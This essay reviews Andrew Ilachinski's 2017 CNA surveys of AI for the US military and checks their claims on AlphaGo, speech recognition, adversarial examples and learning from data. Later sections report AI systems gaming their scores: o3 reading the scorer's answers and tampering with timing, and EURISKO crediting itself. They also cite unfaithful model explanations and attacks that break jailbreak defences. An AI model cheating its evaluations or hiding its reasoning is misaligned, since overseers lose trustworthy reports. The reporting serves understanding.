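# Andrew Ilachinski's 2017 survey of artificial intelligence for the US military, and how it held up

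## The report, its author and how it judged the technology

Andrew Ilachinski's *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017) is a study of artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and autonomous weapons, written to help the US Navy and the wider Department of Defense decide what to investigate next. Ilachinski, a physicist at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), completed it in January 2017. It became public on 7 June, according to *Andrew Ilachinski*, CNA's page of news about him. Most of its roughly 250 pages cover military matters such as drone inventories, procurement and the law of autonomous weapons. But a good part surveys what AI could do at the end of 2016, soon after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go and before the arrival of the large language models that now lead the field. In October 2017 he issued a shorter version, *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*.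 The two are referred to below as the January report and the October report.

### Ilachinski and CNA

Ilachinski took his doctorate at Stony Brook, New York, in 1988. He worked on cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell repeatedly updates by a simple rule based only on its neighbours. He then went to CNA, and Metanexus' *Ilachinski, Andrew*, an older biography, mentions a posting to a naval air station at Whidbey Island, Washington, where he gave technical support to the crews of radar-jamming aircraft. CNA's *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D.* records that while he was there, in the early 1990s, he built an electronic warfare tool that used neural networks. Neural networks became fashionable some twenty years later and are the central technique in his 2017 survey.

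Ilachinski is known mainly for agent-based models of combat. In such a model, the programmer gives each simulated soldier a few rules for responding to nearby friends and enemies, rather than writing an equation for the whole battle. The program runs many times, and the analyst observes how the soldiers behave as a group. Ilachinski wrote two of the earliest models of this kind for land warfare, ISAAC and its successor EINSTein, in studies sponsored by the Marine Corps and the Office of Naval Research. In a guide to the software, CNA credits the two models with inspiring many later ones.

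Ilachinski brought the same way of thinking to the January report. It has a whole chapter on "complex adaptive systems", which are made of many interacting parts that adapt to one another and tend to do things that nobody wrote into the rules. Drones and swarms are among the examples. Ilachinski had good reason to expect surprises from autonomous machines before any neural network played Go, which probably helps explain why he reads the results of 2016 so readily as proof that AI is "fundamentally unpredictable".

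CNA is a not-for-profit research organisation. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a two-page summary of the study, CNA traces its work back 75 years and says it specialises in operational analysis, meaning data-driven advice from analysts with first-hand knowledge of the settings where their clients work. It counts the Navy and the Department of Defense among its sponsors, and has since created a Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence. It is less clear who paid for the January report. The front matter gives a contract number, N00014-11-D-0323, and a notice that the contents do not necessarily represent the sponsor's opinion, but it does not name the sponsor.

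### What the January report was for

Ilachinski calls the study exploratory. Its three goals are to identify technical issues and gaps in analysis, to lay out opportunities and challenges, and to recommend further studies. It ends with ten recommended studies. One would have analysts act as go-betweens for commercial laboratories and the Pentagon. Others would produce a usable framework for the word "autonomy", measures of how well autonomous systems perform, wargames to learn how to fight with them, and new ways of testing machines that keep learning after delivery. The rest concern simulation, teamwork between people and machines, integration into existing forces, hacking, and the ethics of lethal weapons.

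He says openly that the first of these jobs suits institutions that specialise in operational analysis, as CNA does. He also describes the body of the report as one long evidence-based argument for its core thesis, that AI offers this kind of analysis an enormous opportunity. That thesis gave him a reason to favour striking results when choosing what to include. The executive summary begins with ten from 2016 and no disappointments, which don't appear until page 60. This is no reason to distrust the individual facts, most of which carry a footnote (there are more than 725).

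The technical survey is scattered over four places. The first is the list in the executive summary. Pages 21 to 33 have a timeline of AI, robots and swarms and a chart of growing computer power, interspersed with some Pentagon strategy. The AI chapter, on pages 44 to 71, explains the methods, reports the best results and then describes limits and failures. An appendix on pages 245 to 258 collects recent inventions on slides.

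### From perceptrons to deep learning

The survey leans throughout on a distinction of breadth. A narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as playing Go or labelling photographs, and may handle it better than any person. A general AI would perform well across a wide range of mental skills and many kinds of input, and nobody had one in 2016. (In the October report Ilachinski also describes narrow AI as "non-sentient", which muddies things a little, since whether a machine feels anything is a separate matter from how many tasks it can do.)

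Ilachinski compares two ways of building AI systems, as AI chapters of this period usually do. In the top-down approach, people who know a subject write their knowledge as rules. His main example is MYCIN, a Stanford program from the early 1970s that used about 450 rules to diagnose infectious diseases and did better than junior doctors. It took about 20 person-years of research to build. In the bottom-up approach, called machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a procedure for improving, and the system finds the patterns itself.

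Neural networks belong to the second camp. The first mathematical model of a nerve cell dates from 1943, but Ilachinski's account begins in earnest in 1958 with the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs x₁, x₂, …, which are either 0 or 1, by a weight w₁, w₂, … that represents the strength of the connection. It outputs 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It learns by raising the weights when its output for a training example is too low and lowering them when the output is too high. Rosenblatt's hardware version learned to classify simple shapes on a grid of 20 by 20 pixels.

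Then came the first of two "dark periods". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* that a single layer of such units cannot learn even the "exclusive or", the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The reason takes only a few lines:

- Both inputs 0 must give 0, so θ cannot be negative.
- Either input alone must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ.
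- Both inputs together must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ must not exceed θ.

But two numbers that each exceed θ add up to more than 2θ, and 2θ is at least θ when θ is not negative, so no choice of weights works. A hidden layer between input and output solves the problem. One hidden unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit fires when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers lacked a way to train the hidden units, because the training examples give the right answer only for the output.

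In 1986, backpropagation provided a way to train neural networks with hidden layers. The method measures the error at the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, so that every weight gets its own correction. In 1989, researchers proved that networks with hidden layers can in principle represent practically any function, and another group used backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes.

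Around the same time, researchers combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The system finds out when an answer was bad, but not what the right one would have been. TD-Gammon, a 1992 program, taught itself backgammon this way to the level of a strong master. Ilachinski calls its play superhuman, which is an overstatement, since the paper he cites has only "master-level play" in its title. The same learning method did far worse at chess and Go, and Ilachinski attributes the second dark period, which he says ended in 2006, to this failure. He puts most of the blame on the slow processors and small memories of the 1990s. Networks with many hidden layers also had a mathematical problem, in that the corrections backpropagation sends back through them tend either to shrink to almost nothing or to grow out of control.

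"Deep learning" refers to neural networks with many hidden layers. Ilachinski dates its arrival to a fast training procedure that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published in 2006, and to work in 2009 that moved the training onto graphics processors, chips that carry out many small calculations at once. That move made training nearly a hundred times faster.

He gives three causes for the revival: exponentially growing computer power, cheap storage together with a flood of data, and new learning algorithms. This short explanation is still about right, though the third cause looks weaker than it did. The 2006 procedure, which prepared a network one layer at a time, is now little used. Developers still train today's leading systems with the backpropagation of 1986, though with many refinements and vastly more data and hardware.

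### Three tenets and a disclaimer

The core thesis rests on three assumptions, which Ilachinski calls tenets:

- The growth of affordable computing power may bring machines to rough parity with the human brain, possibly within 10 to 15 years.
- AI confined to narrow problems, among them image and speech recognition, trivia, chess and Go, already outperforms people regularly.
- The Pentagon is buying far fewer medium and large drones (1,211 in fiscal year 2012, 31 in the 2017 budget) because earlier purchases met the needs of Iraq and Afghanistan, and because industry developed most of the technology.

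The word "affordable" is essential to the first tenet. Ilachinski estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and he notes in a footnote that a Chinese supercomputer had already reached more than nine times that figure in 2016. The claim must therefore be about price, and the chart in the October report shows how many calculations per second about $1,000 buys. The third tenet is odd because the fact that industry had useful drones ready to sell explains why the military began buying them much better than it explains why the military stopped.

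In introducing his recommendations, Ilachinski warns that "not even AI experts can predict how AI will evolve" in the near term, let alone over ten years or more, and that nobody can predict its effect on military systems. He cites a study of famous AI predictions and their errors by Stuart Armstrong and two co-authors. He does think he can anticipate the difficulties. This distinction is sensible, because one can know that a machine that keeps learning will be hard to certify without knowing how clever it will become.

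Ilachinski does make predictions, despite his disclaimer. The first tenet is a dated but hedged forecast. He also writes that the question is not whether autonomous, AI-driven robots will fill the future of warfare but "when and in what form". In October 2017 he told the magazine Breaking Defense, in a remark that CNA reproduces, that AI would affect human culture more than anything in history, within our lifetime or at least our children's. Given the disclaimer, he can't be expected to have foreseen the pace and details of what followed, but it excuses him less on the general direction, which he was willing to predict.

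### The October report

Ilachinski describes the 28-page October report as an extended version of the January executive summary, and it reads like one. Whole passages, including the disclaimer, are the same. The two differ mostly in emphasis.

In the October version, Ilachinski moved AlphaGo from a list of ten results to its own section, where he also explained neural networks. He revised his account of how the program picks its moves, which had been partly wrong in January. He kept the other nine results and added two: a poker program that beat some of the world's best players over three weeks, and a system that reconstructed faces from brain scans of people looking at pictures of them. He also wrote more about China. In January he had noted that Chinese researchers now led in journal articles on deep learning. In October he added that a major AI conference had, for the first time, accepted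 as many papers from China as from the United States, and that China had declared its aim of dominating the field by 2030.

Ilachinski expands the recommendations from ten to twelve. In one of the new ones, he asks what data the military would need to train its own systems. He had raised this worry in January, in the AI chapter, but it deserved the prominence of a recommendation. AlphaGo had millions of games to learn from and image classifiers had 1.2 million labelled pictures, while government reports on autonomy had paid little attention to where comparable military data would come from. The other new recommendation is to examine uses beyond autonomous weapons, such as sorting intelligence, electronic warfare and cyber defence.

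The shorter October report drops the tenets and the January version's pages on images that fool a classifier, on reasoning, and on past failures of automated systems. It replaces them with a few sentences of caution, such as that AlphaGo's success holds only for well-defined problems with plenty of training data, and that the technologies fully autonomous weapons require may not all advance at the same rate. Someone who read only the October report would get a fair idea of what AI had done but would learn less about where it failed.

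### Reading it nearly ten years on

The 2017 survey contains different kinds of statements, so marking each one right or wrong as of December 2026 would be unfair to it in some places and too kind in others.

Ilachinski's statement that speech recognition had reached human parity can be checked by comparing it with what the researchers measured in the paper he cites. Later progress doesn't affect whether he summarized that paper accurately. His summaries are worth checking because the survey contains errors that a second reading would have caught. He places the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the official birth of AI, in Britain, though it took place in New Hampshire. He also puts less than a decade between the computer Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 and AlphaGo's Go victory in 2016, after giving the gap as 20 years a few pages earlier.

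Judging a limit that Ilachinski described means checking whether it existed when he wrote and how long it lasted. For example, his statement that no system could yet combine perceiving, planning and responding in an uncertain environment may have been true in 2016 even if systems overcame that limit soon afterwards. How long a limit lasted matters mainly where he suggests that it was inherent in the method.

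Ilachinski's own expectations, especially the first tenet, should be judged only by what happened, allowing for every "may" and "possibly" he attached. He also repeats other people's forecasts, such as a Bank of America Merrill Lynch estimate that robots and smart machines would perform 45% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from about 10% in 2016. If that estimate was wrong, the error is mainly the bank's, but Ilachinski is responsible for printing it without comment when he warns elsewhere in the report against believing such numbers.

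## AlphaGo and the other results of 2016

Ilachinski opens the January report with a list of ten results. AlphaGo comes first and gets far more space than any of the others. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Ilachinski calls Lee the reigning world champion, which is not quite right, since Go has no single world title and Ke Jie of China was ranked first at the time.

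### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Ilachinski explains AlphaGo by contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue relied on an evaluation function, a formula that gives any position on the board a score. IBM's engineers wrote it by hand, with thousands of adjustable numbers in it, and a grandmaster helped to refine it. During a game the machine tried out continuations seven or eight moves ahead for each player, scoring about 200 million positions a second. Ilachinski calls this style "brute force" and classes Deep Blue as essentially an expert system. (He adds that it settled its final form by playing several thousand games against itself, which sits awkwardly beside "handcrafted". In October he left that sentence out.)

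AlphaGo's designers also needed a way to score positions, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist ever found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn them. Silver and Hassabis (2016) describe in *AlphaGo* how their team at DeepMind, a Google company, did this. The team first built a "policy network", a neural network that predicts the next move from a given position. They trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. They then strengthened it by reinforcement learning, having versions of the network play thousands of games against each other. They also used self-play games to train a second network, the "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position.

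During a game, AlphaGo combined the two networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that plays out many possible continuations and tallies the results. The policy network narrowed the search to a few promising moves at each turn. The value network evaluated the positions reached, so the program didn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo then played the move that had done best in these simulations.

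That last stage contradicts the January report, in which Ilachinski writes that AlphaGo "does not use look-ahead search" and takes in the whole board as one pattern. The mistake has some basis, since Silver and Hassabis found that the policy network alone, with no search, could beat the best earlier Go programs, which searched enormous trees. But the system that beat Lee did search, though it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, and Ilachinski's October report mentions the small set of positions it selected for looking ahead. The error made AlphaGo and Deep Blue look more different than they were. Both looked ahead and scored the positions they found, but AlphaGo was new in having learned where to look and how to score.

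### How hard was Go?

Both reports put the complexity of Go "almost 240 orders of magnitude" above that of chess. The figure comes from a rough count of possible games. If a player has about b legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about d turns, there are about bᵈ possible games. The usual estimates are 35 moves and 80 turns for chess, and 250 moves and 150 turns for Go. That gives about 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁴ games for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰ for Go, a difference of about 236 orders of magnitude.

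The arithmetic is fine, but the number is a poor measure of how much harder Go is to play well. Ilachinski at one point describes it as the number of moves a system has to search before deciding, but no program searches the whole tree in either game. Even a tree of 10¹²⁴ games is far too large. The October report includes a more useful comparison, with smaller numbers. Ilachinski writes that looking three moves ahead for each player takes roughly two billion evaluations in chess (35⁶) and 250 trillion in Go (250⁶). At Deep Blue's speed, and without shortcuts, that is about nine seconds for chess and two weeks for Go. Programmers also had no good formula for scoring Go positions.

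Ilachinski gives differing accounts of how far off experts had thought a win like AlphaGo's was. The estimate is 15 to 20 years in the executive summary, at least another decade in the AI chapter, and "still decades in the future" in the pages on technological change. He cites the same *Wired* article for the first two. Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that experts had predicted it would take at least ten more years. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier Go programs, had also guessed perhaps ten years. Breaking Defense's *‘Landmark Event’ In Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says that experts had ruled out such a win within their lifetimes only months before it happened. Ten years looks like the best-supported estimate.

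Ilachinski is also wrong to say that experts held to this forecast "right up until" Lee's defeat in March 2016. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January, which gave experts good reason to reconsider before the Lee match. His basic point still holds, because something specialists expected in the 2020s happened in 2015. But he weakens it by giving the gap since Deep Blue's victory as "just nine years", when it was almost 19. This error matters more than most because the passage argues that technological change is accelerating.

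### Did the method generalise?

Ilachinski thought AlphaGo was more noteworthy than Deep Blue because its learning method could be applied to other problems. By October he went further, writing that essentially the same method might equal or exceed people at "anything easier than Go", which covered a vast range of problems. The same passage includes his caveat about well-defined problems with plenty of training data.

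CNA cleared that report for release on 16 October 2017. Two days later, DeepMind announced a program that had learned Go without human data. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how the program began with random play and learned only from games against itself. It used one network where AlphaGo had two, and its only input was the positions of the stones, with no features designed by people. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. At the launch of CNA's new AI centre, Ilachinski called it "one of the landmark events in the century we are now in", Breaking Defense reported. He also drew a lesson for the Pentagon: "You can't precertify where these systems are going to go".

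AlphaGo Zero still played only Go. The better test of his claim came in December, when Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero. They applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), giving it nothing but the rules. For any position the network produces a list of move probabilities, p, and a prediction of the result, v. The program searches ahead with the network's guidance, and the search yields an improved list of probabilities, π. When the game ends, its actual result is z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

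(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second moves the network's initial assessment of a position towards the one produced by the search. The third penalises very large weights. As the network improves, it makes the search more effective, and the search then produces better examples for training the network.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built in the Deep Blue tradition, after four hours of training. It trained that quickly partly because the team used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The fully trained version played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo, winning 90 games and losing 8. Chess programmers objected that the match conditions had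 handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero won a longer and fairer match in 2018.

In January 2017 Ilachinski wrote that chess programs all still relied on Deep Blue's brute-force approach. That was fair at the time but was out of date in less than a year. In 2020 the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a neural network to score positions.

The method did generalise, though "easier than Go" was a poor guide to where it would work. Silver and colleagues say that Go suits their kind of network unusually well, because its rules are the same all over the board and don't change if the board is rotated or reflected. Chess has a far smaller game tree but suits the network less well, because its pawns move only forwards and its queen can cross the whole board in one move. Silver and colleagues still had to train a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero still counts as narrow AI by Ilachinski's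 definition.

The three games have exact rules and clear results, and programs can easily play millions of practice rounds. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) reduced the need for exact rules by learning its own model of the game. AlphaProof (2024) applied the approach to mathematics, where a computer can check each proof as strictly as it can score a game. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Many tasks that people consider easier than Go, such as tidying a kitchen, lack these features of games. Silver and Hassabis had also hoped for progress on protein folding, which DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved mainly by training on known protein structures rather than through self-play.

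### The wider list and the table of milestones

Ilachinski offers his ten results as evidence that it has become "almost routine" for AI to outperform people at specific tasks. Only three compare a machine's performance with a person's, in Go, speech recognition and reading mammograms. In the others, a machine did something new, such as finding a route on the London Underground or devising a way to encrypt messages.

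His table of milestones in the AI chapter supports the claim better. It has 13 entries, from a naval war game in 1981 to Go in 2016. The first eight, none of which used deep learning, span thirty years. The last five all used it and fall within four years. That looks like acceleration, but two of the five, "speech recognition" in 2013 and "voice recognition" in 2016, are the same ability listed twice, and all three entries dated 2013 are based on papers from 2016.

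**Speech recognition.** Ilachinski's statement that AI had "reached human parity in conversational speech" follows the title of its source, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). The researchers tested Microsoft's system on two sets of recorded English telephone calls, Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat freely. To measure human accuracy, Microsoft added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without comment. One transcriber typed up each call and a second corrected it.

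This measured ordinary professional work rather than the best a careful listener can do. IBM's researchers measured human error again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), using the result from their best transcriber after quality checks. The figures below show the percentage of words wrong, and Microsoft's are the versions revised in February 2017.

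| Recordings | Microsoft's transcribers | Microsoft's system | IBM's best transcriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| CallHome | 11.3% | 11.0% | 6.8% |

By IBM's standard, the machine came close to a good human transcriber on Switchboard but made about 60% more errors than one on CallHome, where the researchers called parity "a distant dream". They noted that nearly all the training data resembled Switchboard, which left systems poorly prepared for casual talk. Ilachinski reported his source accurately but did not say that "parity" meant matching routine transcription of two sets of phone calls. Microsoft went on to reach a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard later in 2017, and automatic transcription is now an everyday feature of phones and video meetings.

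Ilachinski writes in the executive summary that a translation algorithm "invented its own 'interlingua' language" to translate more effectively between any two languages. He cites a Google blog post of 27 September 2016, but that post announced an earlier system that handled one pair of languages at a time. The finding comes from *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), a paper that Google researchers published in November. They trained a single network on several language pairs at once and found that it could translate between two languages that had not been paired in its training data. When they plotted the network's internal activity, they saw what they called "a form of interlingua", in which sentences with the same meaning had similar representations whatever the language.

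That falls short of inventing a language, and in the body of the report Ilachinski writes more carefully that the researchers "suspect" it. "More effectively" is also only partly right. Sharing one network helped languages with little training data, but the largest model, covering 12 pairs, translated slightly worse than separate models did. In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018), another team deliberately built a shared layer into the network and got significantly better translations between unpaired languages, so whatever common code had emerged by itself left room for improvement. The underlying idea has still lasted very well. Today's language models handle dozens of languages in one network and carry over much of what they learn in one to the others.

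The mammogram result is the least accurate item on the list. According to Ilachinski, a diagnosis system at the Houston Methodist Research Institute reviewed millions of mammograms with 99% accuracy, 30 times faster than people. The paper he cites, by Patel and colleagues, has "NLP and data mining" in its title. NLP (natural language processing) software works on text, and this program extracted findings from the written reports of radiologists and pathologists. It did not examine X-rays or diagnose anyone. The study covered just over 500 patients, all with breast cancer, and the 99% is how reliably the software extracted facts from their records.

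Software that does read the images came from the deep learning methods that had already succeeded at labelling photos. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI support. AI-supported screening detected more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Ilachinski was right that AI would matter in breast screening, but the result he cited didn't show it.

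**Turing Learning** is a method of watching a swarm of robots move and working out the rules they follow. As Ilachinski explains it, a computer evolves two populations of programs. One consists of guesses at the rules, which a second swarm acts out, and the other of detectors that classify a swarm as real or imitation. The computer rewards detectors for correct classifications and guesses for imitations that are classified as real, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as similar behaviour.

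Ilachinski credits the method to Harvard, but only one of its three inventors, Melvin Gauci, had moved there. The other two, Wei Li and Roderich Gross, worked at the University of Sheffield. Ilachinski also thought the method might one day let military swarms adapt by observing enemy ones, but it seems to have stayed a niche method in swarm robotics. The idea of a contest between a forger and a detective was much more successful in generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, which apply it to a pair of neural networks. They dominated computer-generated imagery for several years until other methods overtook them. Two more of the ten results, the short video clips and the encryption scheme, came from contests between networks.

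The table of milestones gives 2008 as the year AI surpassed people at poker, yet the October list of breakthroughs includes the poker victory of early 2017. Ilachinski explains in a footnote that success at poker takes an ability to bluff and to cope with imperfect information, but that was equally true in 2008. The two victories were in different forms of the game. In 2008 a program called Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals at two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The 2017 program, Libratus, beat four leading professionals at the no-limit version, in which a player may bet any amount up to everything they have on the table, so there are vastly more possible situations and bluffs can do much more damage. A successor, Pluribus, won at six-player tables in 2019.

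Poker is also a good test of the phrase "anything easier than Go", because AlphaGo's method doesn't directly apply to it. A Go position has a definite value that both players can try to work out, but the value of a poker hand depends on what each player believes about cards they can't see. A program that always makes the same bet with the same hand also lets its opponents infer its cards. Libratus used no deep learning. It worked out a strategy by playing against itself and reducing its regret, meaning the gap between what it won and what other choices would have won. During the match, it used extra computing time on each difficult hand. Noam Brown, who built it with Tuomas Sandholm, later joined OpenAI and worked on language models that also do better when given more computing time to answer.

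## What the survey said AI could not yet do

The last twelve pages of the AI chapter in Ilachinski's January report turn from AI's successes to its limits and failures. Neural networks are still opaque and easy to fool, as he describes. Other weaknesses he describes seemed just as basic in 2016 but were overcome within a few years, among them the need for labelled data and the difficulty of reasoning. This was mostly due to language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text, which he did not anticipate.

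### Opacity

AlphaGo's programmers could inspect every number in its networks and still not explain why it chose one move over another. In the executive summary, Ilachinski generalizes this into a "fundamental tradeoff" between having an AI reach a given level of performance and being able to understand how it does so. In the October report, he calls the unknowability "irreducible". This worried him because testers need some idea of what a weapon will do before anyone deploys it.

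JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, published a survey of AI for the Pentagon in January 2017. In passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the panel calls deep networks "almost unknowably intricate" and warns that they fail in ways for which people have little intuition. JASON says this is "currently" so, which is a safer claim than Ilachinski's that a system can either perform well or be understood. His examples of strong but opaque systems show that a system can perform well without being understood, but not that strong performance rules out understanding.

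The most direct test of the trade-off uses AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept an idea only if it was rare in human games and a weaker program improved after training on examples of it. They then gave four leading grandmasters chess puzzles, showed them AlphaZero's solutions and tested them on new positions, where all four did better than before. The sample was tiny, and the players learned a few ideas rather than how the whole program works. Still, AlphaZero got no weaker as people understood more of it, so the trade-off isn't strict.

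A full explanation is still not available, however. In December 2026 the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its language models moved away from trying to explain them completely, which had proved difficult. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team is having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

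Ilachinski wanted an operator to be able to ask, "Why did the system choose to take action X?" A language model will answer fluently, but the reason it gives may not be the real one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

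### Adversarial examples

The second limit Ilachinski describes is that a network that usually does well can fail badly on an input that looks ordinary to a person. His example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). The full numbers are in CNA's slides *What is AI?* (2019). A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Someone then adds a faint pattern, which the network labels "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when shown it alone. The combined image still looks like the same panda, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

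Ilachinski calls the added pattern "a random image". It looks like coloured static, but Goodfellow and colleagues calculated it from the network itself. They started with the loss, J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network is about an image x whose correct label is y. The θ stands for the network's weights. Training changes the weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to make the loss larger:

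x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows whether raising each value in the image would increase or decrease the error. The attacker shifts every value by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

A calculated change to an image can affect a network far more than a random change of the same size. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of size m and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that helps the attack, the total moves by εmn. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about εm√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the calculated pattern has nearly 400 times the effect of a random one. A deep network is more complicated than one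 sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it behaves enough like one for tiny changes to add up in the same way.

Ilachinski gets the more important points right. He writes that every deep network has such blind spots, and that an image that fools one network often fools others with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore prepare such an image on their own network, without access to the enemy's. He also describes the reverse error, in which a network labels pure static as a lion with near-total confidence.

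Later researchers found similar weaknesses in systems far better than people at their task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program built on AlphaGo's methods. Amateurs could easily beat their program, but it usually beat KataGo by luring KataGo into misjudging large rings of stones. The attack used legal but strange moves rather than invisible changes to the input. Researchers then tried several defences, including training KataGo against the attack, but newly trained attackers got past them.

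Defences for language models have done little better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences against prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Training on adversarial examples makes image classifiers harder to fool, but it usually makes them somewhat less accurate on normal pictures, and nobody has removed the weakness.

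### Programs that cheat

Ilachinski ends the chapter with a list of failures. Some involve hardly any AI, such as the Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported American missiles in 1983. The oldest example, and the most relevant today, is EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and ranked them by how useful they had been. One rule kept rising in the rankings although it seemed to do nothing. Ilachinski writes that EURISKO had inserted its own name as a creator, but in Lenat's account the rule itself looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of their discoverers.

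*Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ilachinski's sequel to the January report, included the headline "When bots teach themselves to cheat" in a list of AI hype. His view in 2017 had been more accurate. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a recent case of such cheating. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a program that did a calculation quickly. o3's program searched the scoring software's working data for the answer, returned that, and interfered with the timing. Like the earlier system, o3 raised its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

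Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist messages. Ilachinski treats Tay as a case of biased data, in which the bot picked up the social norms of the people it talked to. But Microsoft, in the statement he cites, blamed a coordinated attack by some users, and in many of the worst messages Tay was repeating what users had told it to repeat. The incident therefore looks more like an early form of the attacks on today's language models.

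### Labelled data

In 2014, image classifiers learned from 1.2 million pictures that people had labeled and sorted into 1,000 categories. Ilachinski asked where the military would find comparable data, and warned that a system might learn the wrong lesson from hidden patterns in such data. CNA later gave the example of a system that learned to associate colon cancer with the clinics where doctors had sent patients.

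People can learn a new category from a few examples, an ability Ilachinski called "as yet, unavailable" to AI. In a footnote he mentioned a possible breakthrough, a Google system that could recognise a new kind of object from one picture, though only after training on several hundred other categories.

Cummings (2017), a robotics professor at Duke University and former Navy fighter pilot, made much the same complaint that January in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, writing that two well-known studies had each needed 10 million labelled images. But one of them, by Google researchers, used 10 million *unlabelled* frames from YouTube videos. The network first found patterns in the frames, and the researchers then used labelled photographs to teach it some 22,000 categories. It identified 15.8% of test images correctly. Ilachinski says the network learned without labels, which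 is right for the first stage but leaves out the second.

That two-stage method pointed to a solution. Text can serve as its own label, because the next word is already on the page. A language model assigns a probability, p, to each possible next word. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce −log p for the word that actually follows, summed over an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that a large enough model, GPT-3, could then pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

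Something similar happened with pictures. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million web images and the text that accompanied them. It then matched the accuracy of a standard 2015 classifier on the 1,000 categories without using any of the labelled training pictures.

Ilachinski was right that AI could not yet learn from a few examples, and that ability arrived within about four years. But the amount of data needed for training grew. Today's language models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. Training this way works better for subjects people write about on the internet than for secret ones. In 2020, Ilachinski asked how anyone could train a system to jam an enemy's radars when the signals those radars would use in wartime might be unknown, and language models haven't solved that problem.

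### Tasks that take a person seconds

Ilachinski noticed that the successes of narrow AI were all in tasks that people could do quickly and that turned a fairly simple input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "dog". He wrote that if a person needs only seconds for a task, current AI "can probably automate" it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had published a similar rule two months earlier, with a limit of one second. Ilachinski fitted chess and Go into his version by saying that a single glance at the board gives a player all the information needed for a move. That is true, but good players then think about the position for minutes, and AlphaGo also searched ahead.

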